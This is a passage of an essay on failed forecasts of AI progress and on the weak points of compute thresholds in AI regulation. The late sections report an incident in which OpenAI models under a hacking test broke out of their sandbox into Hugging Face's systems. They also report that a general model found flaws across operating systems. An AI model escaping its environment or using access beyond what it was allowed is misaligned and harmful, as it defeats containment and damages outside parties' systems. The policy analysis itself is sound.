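The two protein entries come from Mohammed AlQuraishi, who extrapolated the trend in contest scores but did not predict which design would achieve those scores. So, on a strict reading, there is no record of anyone giving a date or a number for one of these transfers in advance.

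People foresaw direction more often than timing or size, but this is weak evidence of foresight. The transformer's inventors could carry out their own plan for images, and five of them published an image version within eight months, so the first row partly records intentions. A statement that something "might" work can hardly turn out wrong. Nobody has counted the proposed uses that later failed. If the inventors of every new design suggest five other uses and one succeeds, a history of the successes will make them all look far-sighted. The empty cells may show only that researchers seldom write down dates and numbers.

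We learn more from the recorded doubts. ECMWF scientists built the first network of this kind for global weather, yet still thought such networks would struggle to compete. Eleven months before the image transformer, the Lausanne researchers, who had already trained an attention network on small pictures, wrote that full attention couldn't handle bigger ones. Both groups knew these architectures could be tried in a new field, but they underestimated how much coarser tokens, larger networks and more data would improve the results.

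### Opinion in March 2022

In March 2022, while the transfers were still under way, Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* reported what several researchers expected. The transformer had already caught up with convolutional networks on photographs, but no neural network had yet beaten Europe's leading weather simulation.

Neil Houlsby, who helped develop the image transformer, thought it "quite likely" that vision transformers or their derivatives would replace convolutional networks in the "midterm future". Atlas Wang of the University of Texas expected future models to combine the two, and warned against assuming that the transformer would be the final design. Wang and Maithra Raghu of Google correctly saw potential in single models that process text, images and video together. Houlsby's forecast is harder to judge, because "midterm" does not specify a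 date. Purely convolutional networks matched image transformers in 2023, but that does not rule out their replacement, because engineers may abandon a design that is just as good.

Wang described a pair of transformers that had learned to generate faces from more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. He considered this more surprising than the success at labelling photographs. The article doesn't mention diffusion models, although they had beaten the leading rival on ImageNet ten months earlier and soon took over image generation. It also doesn't mention weather or writing code. These omissions prove little, since one article can't cover everything, but they fit a common pattern in which observers extrapolate from the success of the current leading design and overlook alternatives.

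### Python programs in the expert surveys

Remarks like these survive by chance. Surveys and forecasting contests are more systematic, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and keep every answer. However, they test forecasts of AI capability in general, and capability can improve through more data, more compute or better training as well as through architecture transfer.

The survey question closest to one of the transfers is about programming. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues collected answers from 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016. They asked 36 of them when AI, given only a specification and several examples, would be able to write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The combined answers gave a 50% chance within 8.2 years, or by the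 summer of 2024.

Codex appeared in the summer of 2021, three years before the forecast date, but whether it met the description is debatable. It solved 28.8% of its test problems in one attempt, and it had probably seen quicksort many times in its training data. If the milestone requires solving most such problems in one attempt, models reached it by 2023, about a year early. Either way the researchers were a little too cautious, though half of all such events should happen before their 50% dates.

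Other answers in the same survey were much further off, and not always in the same direction. The researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee in 5.6 years, around the start of 2022. In late 2023, surveyors still listed this among the tasks that would need substantial progress in robotics.

Forecasters apparently didn't expect the Python milestone any sooner as it approached. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated the question in late 2019, and the median answer was a 50% chance within ten years, or by 2029. Codex appeared less than two years after the survey. Only eleven people answered this version of the question, too few to show that opinion had shifted, but there is no sign that they thought the milestone was near.

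*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares three surveys that asked the much broader question of when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecast year for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved only one year earlier between the first two surveys, although AlphaFold 2, the image transformer, GPT-3 and Codex all appeared in that period. It then moved thirteen years earlier in the next twelve months, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. For 32 narrower tasks, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

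The wording of the question had a bigger effect than any of these events. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked one group for the year by which there would be a given chance that machines could do every task, and the answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. They gave a second group the years and asked for the chances, and the answers implied 34 years. A third group estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their combined answer was 2116. An average date from such a survey is therefore a poor guide to when something will happen, although changes in the answers to an identical question may still be informative.

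### A contest on mathematics problems

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped create a test of competition mathematics called MATH, set up a forecasting contest. Professional forecasters predicted what the best score on each of four AI tests would be in June of each of the next four years. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool, and forecasters earned more for giving accurate probabilities.

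The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 30, 2022, and Google published a result of 50.3% that day. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reported that this result was far in the tail of the forecasters' probability distribution. They had not expected scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, predicting 57.1% when the result was 68%. Scores on a test of video understanding rose somewhat faster than they had predicted. Progress was slower than they had predicted on the fourth test, which measures how well image networks resist deliberately misleading changes to pictures.

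The forecasters may have been better than their results suggest. The contest's software limited how wide a range of outcomes they could enter, the MATH forecast would have been much closer if the deadline had been one day earlier, and they may not have tried hard enough. As a check, Steinhardt pointed to a separate forecast he had bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety had also expected slower progress, giving about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

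Steinhardt argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. His evidence was his own earlier doubts and his memory that at least one person had called the MATH test pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do; he had no recorded predictions. A reader commenting on the post suggested looking at how scores on other new tests had changed. On LAMBADA, which tests language models, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew of such cases would have allowed for a wider range of outcomes on MATH.

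Some later forecasts were closer. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the median forecasts in a survey with the results on five tests.

| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
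| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The starting scores leave out OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7% and the FrontierMath score to 24%, so participants who knew about o3 could forecast those two scores much more easily.

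### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the longest series of such exercises. In its 2022 tournament, the subject experts gave the AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, so knowledge of the field apparently helped with AI. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed about equally well over all 38 questions.

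In mid-2025 the institute started a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to its report *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. These are seven mathematical questions with a prize of a million dollars each. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

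That doesn't make a 60% chance by 2040 wrong, but other forecasts clearly put the same event too late. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined estimate for solving such a problem without human help was 27 years, or 2050. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median forecast of more than a thousand AI researchers in December 2024 was later still, about 2054, though the event was less than two years away. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the institute's panel in August 2025, had himself given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the event. He did so in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

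Some of the panel's short-term forecasts were overtaken almost at once. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, in hours of expert human work. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on April 20, 2026. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

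In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the panel and elsewhere with the results. He had predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel had. The top score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Participants in Epoch AI's survey had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right, so a forecast's accuracy can depend heavily on who is asked.

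Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

The missed forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they have a common cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. If a trend continues unexpectedly, every forecast that depends on it will be too low. If progress had slowed instead, the same people would have looked too optimistic about everything.

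Even forecasters known for expecting fast progress have been surprised. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described AI systems rapidly taking over AI research in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called an acceleration of this size due to AI "very unexpected" and moved their forecasts for fully automated AI research earlier, to 2027. Their revision is based on an uncertain estimate, and AI research has not been fully automated.

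### Predictable averages and unpredictable skills

Ganguli and colleagues offered an explanation in 2022 for why forecasts of particular tests go wrong so easily. Developers can predict roughly how far a language model's overall error will fall, but any single skill is only a tiny part of that total. If overall performance were the average of 1,000 equally important tasks, a jump in accuracy from 0% to 80% on one of them would raise the average by just 0.08 percentage points. They compare this with the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day.

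In one of the paper's examples, Google trained models to write programs. The share of programs that solved a given problem hardly changed while the models grew about a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% as they grew from 68 billion to 138 billion weights. All-or-nothing scoring may explain part of that jump. Another example is DeepMind's language model Gopher. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, every version with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

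People may also not think of a skill at all, a problem that no scoring rule can solve. Ganguli and colleagues tried out language models as recommendation systems, a use that researchers rarely studied at the time, and there was no existing test whose scores anyone could have forecast. The models weren't specially designed for this, but they got better at it as they grew.

This suggests that researchers can forecast part of the gain from transferring an architecture once they have started trying it. Others have found similar smooth curves for images, video and mathematics, so a team can use a few small training runs in a new field to estimate how far a larger network will reduce the overall error. Before those runs, the team has no curve to extend. Even with a good curve for overall error, it can't tell from the curve when the network will beat the best specialised method at the task people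 care about.

### Memories of having known, and of having been shocked

Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember an outcome as more predictable than it seemed beforehand. The transformer's inventors may have shown this bias. By 2024, NVIDIA's account of their original ambition included biological data, which their 2017 paper doesn't mention. People who made no forecast can similarly misjudge what others should have known. After the MATH result, one commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that forecasters should have assigned more than a 5% chance even to a score of 80%, though the commenter admitted that this was "posthoc".

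People can also exaggerate how surprised they were. A surprising result sounds more important, and a story about overcoming doubt, like the one GitHub's engineers told, is good publicity for a product. Quanta Magazine reported that the image transformer's accuracy of over 90% was "far better" than anything Alexey Dosovitskiy, who led the work, had expected. But the best score in the 2020 paper was 88.55%, and only later versions passed 90%. There is no known written forecast by Dosovitskiy from before the experiments, so it is unclear which result surprised him or by how much.

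Written forecasts can correct such memories. AlphaFold 2 astonished AlQuraishi in 2020, but his written forecast, which covered only the overall shape of proteins, was off by just two years.

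## What do these surprises mean for rules that try to catch dangerous capabilities?

Researchers seldom predicted when a transferred architecture would succeed or how large the gain would be, so governments can't rely on forecasts to decide which models need safeguards. Rules for advanced AI instead select models by features that officials can check early, mainly training compute and the range of tasks a model is meant for. AlphaFold 2 perhaps made the largest leap of all the transfers, yet its training compute was far below every threshold now in force. It is a research tool, but a specialised model in a more hazardous field could improve just as suddenly with as little compute.

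### The thresholds and their legal status

The European Union's AI Act has two compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document the model and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk too. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

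California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish their safety practices and report the most serious incidents to the state (California Assembly, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

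President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required developers to report their training plans and safety tests to the federal government for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and SB 53 has no lower threshold for biology.

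### How much compute AlphaFold 2 needed

Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2's training took about 3 × 10^21 operations. The final training run took 128 chip cores about eleven days, or 950,400 seconds. Each core can perform at most about 6.15 × 10^13 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that speed:

128 × 6.15 × 10^13 × 950,400 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^21

The figure leaves out the trial versions that DeepMind discarded.

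| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Threshold divided by AlphaFold 2's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | In force, as a guideline | 33 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | In force | 3,300 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | 33,000 |
| US order of 2023, biological sequences | 10^23 | Revoked | 33 |
| US order of 2023, other models | 10^26 | Revoked | 33,000 |

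Other famous transfers also used little computing power by this standard. Even with its chips running at full speed, the largest image transformer of 2020 would have used only 1.3 × 10^22 operations in training. On the same assumption, GraphCast, the weather network that Google DeepMind trained for about four weeks on 32 newer chips, would have used about 2 × 10^22.

A compute threshold low enough to include AlphaFold 2 would also include many harmless models. For example, the largest ResNet in the 2020 comparison with image transformers only labeled photographs, but it took slightly more compute to train than AlphaFold 2.

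### Specialised biological models

Specialised models escape the rules because of their narrow scope as well as their compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's position that a model competent only at a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose. A protein model of any size would probably be outside the systemic-risk rules for the same reason, and the Commission can add only general-purpose models to them. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. SB 53 similarly applies only to models designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks.

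Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, shows how these conditions combine. Its design, which relies mostly on convolutions, descends from one that researchers had developed as an alternative to the transformer for language. The largest version has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each letter:

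6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

That is 22 times the revoked threshold for biological models but well below the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. A lower threshold for one hazardous field can catch large specialised models without affecting chatbots or photo software. It would still have missed AlphaFold 2, which succeeded more because of its design than its size.

California's lawmakers knew about this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 because a focus on "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold of 10^26. A California Assembly analysis lists the exclusion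 of models below that threshold among the changes made to overcome opposition. In the final text, California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

### Leading models below 10^26

The same threshold now misses some leading general models too. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts. A commenter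 there noted that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold.

If Anthropic's smaller models fall below SB 53's compute threshold, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the law, but duties that apply to individual models, such as publishing a report before release, don't cover those smaller models. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of them.

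A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using 10^25 about 28 months later. The Commission must adjust its threshold when technology requires it, but a lower threshold would also cover more harmless models. backslashN worries about international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters, since capable models might soon need too little compute for such monitoring to detect.

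### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, is the main defence of these rules. Developers can estimate compute before they start training, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. A threshold spares most small companies any paperwork, and among general models of similar design, more compute usually brings more ability. Heim and Koessler propose that regulators use compute as an initial filter to choose which models to examine more closely, then use later tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

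Sara Hooker, who proposed the idea of the hardware lottery, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. This is a stronger objection to relying on compute alone than to using it as a filter to choose which models to test further. Later tests can clear harmless models that the filter flags, but nobody runs those tests on the dangerous models it misses. Architecture transfer mostly causes misses, so a compute filter is a reasonable way to find general models, but finding specialised ones requires a separate method.

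The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53 on different grounds. Governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. A law that makes companies disclose what they know can provide evidence for better rules. However, that evidence will come mainly from developers of the largest general models and include little about small specialised ones.

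Some dangerous events would escape the rules even if the compute threshold were lower. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. KQED explains that the law requires reports only of incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

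### Testing one field at a time

Regulators could instead require tests of dangerous abilities in each hazardous field, whatever the model's size. This is fairly practical for specialised models. A model that works only with DNA can't write malicious software, so biologists can concentrate on a short list of tests. But a university group may be unable to afford independent testing, and somebody has to decide which small models need it. One workable rule would require testing when a model learned from certain kinds of data, as in the 2023 order, and also performs well above the best earlier system in that field.

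General models are much harder to test this way, because nobody can list everything they might do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Testers need secure facilities as well as good questions, because a test can itself create danger. This happened in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI had switched off the safety filters to find out how well its models could hack.

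California may move in this direction. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. These proposals are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work on them with the legislature from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

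### Improvement curves and withheld data

Tests at several sizes can give earlier warning than a test of the finished model. Suppose a new specialised network succeeds at a worrying task in 2% of attempts after 10^19 operations of training, 5% after 10^20 and 12% after 10^21. If the pattern continues, it will succeed in about 29% of attempts after 10^22 operations, which is still only a tenth of the lowest threshold in use. A regulator who saw the first three results could ask for safeguards before the larger run. One small test would not be enough, because an architecture's advantage can grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

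Laboratories are discussing a related measure for general models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit accounts for better methods, because they also lower the loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after the first stage of training, but it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A loss limit would also be hard to apply to specialised models, because the error in predicting DNA can't be compared with the error in predicting English.

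Developers can also withhold dangerous material from training. The Evo 2 team left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and reported that the model then performed poorly on such sequences. This safeguard requires no compute threshold and is applied before training. But developers must know which data to leave out, and the omission may make the model less useful for legitimate medical research. The safeguard is also weaker when anyone can download the weights, as with Evo 2, because others can train the model further.

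### Surprises in general models

The transfer of architectures between fields may matter less to regulators now than it did in 2020. If one large model can already write code, interpret pictures and answer questions about biology, a laboratory no longer has to adapt a design and train it again for each field. The surprises would then be skills that the developer didn't intend to teach.

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind provided evidence for this in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). They gave the video-generating model Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction, without training it further for the task. They tried 62 kinds of task informally and measured performance on seven, in 18,384 videos altogether. The model could outline objects, remove noise from pictures and trace a route through a maze. It solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes within ten attempts,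 while its predecessor, released about five months earlier, solved 14%.

Veo 3's skills were uneven. In edge detection, its best of ten attempts scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for a specialised system. Google hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't tell how many similar examples the model had seen. A language model also rewrites users' instructions before Veo receives them, though the team found that a language model alone couldn't reliably solve the main visual puzzles. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 kinds of reasoning and reached a more cautious conclusion, with promising results on short, local problems but weak ones on long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic.

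Computer security offers newer and more serious evidence. The California Assembly paper describes how Anthropic's general model Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, one of them 27 years old. Finding flaws in software requires much of the same knowledge as writing it, so a developer who improves a model's programming may improve its hacking too. In the Hugging Face incident, where the models used their hacking ability was more surprising than the ability itself, which OpenAI was testing.

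But developers still train specialised models separately on scientific data, including AlphaFold 3, Evo 2 and the leading weather networks. A general agent that can write and run programs could also operate such a model, giving its user both sets of abilities. Regulators therefore need to watch for both kinds of model. They usually know which companies and general models to watch, but not which skill will appear next. A dangerous specialised model could come from a small laboratory they haven't identified, even if they know which skill to worry about in that field.
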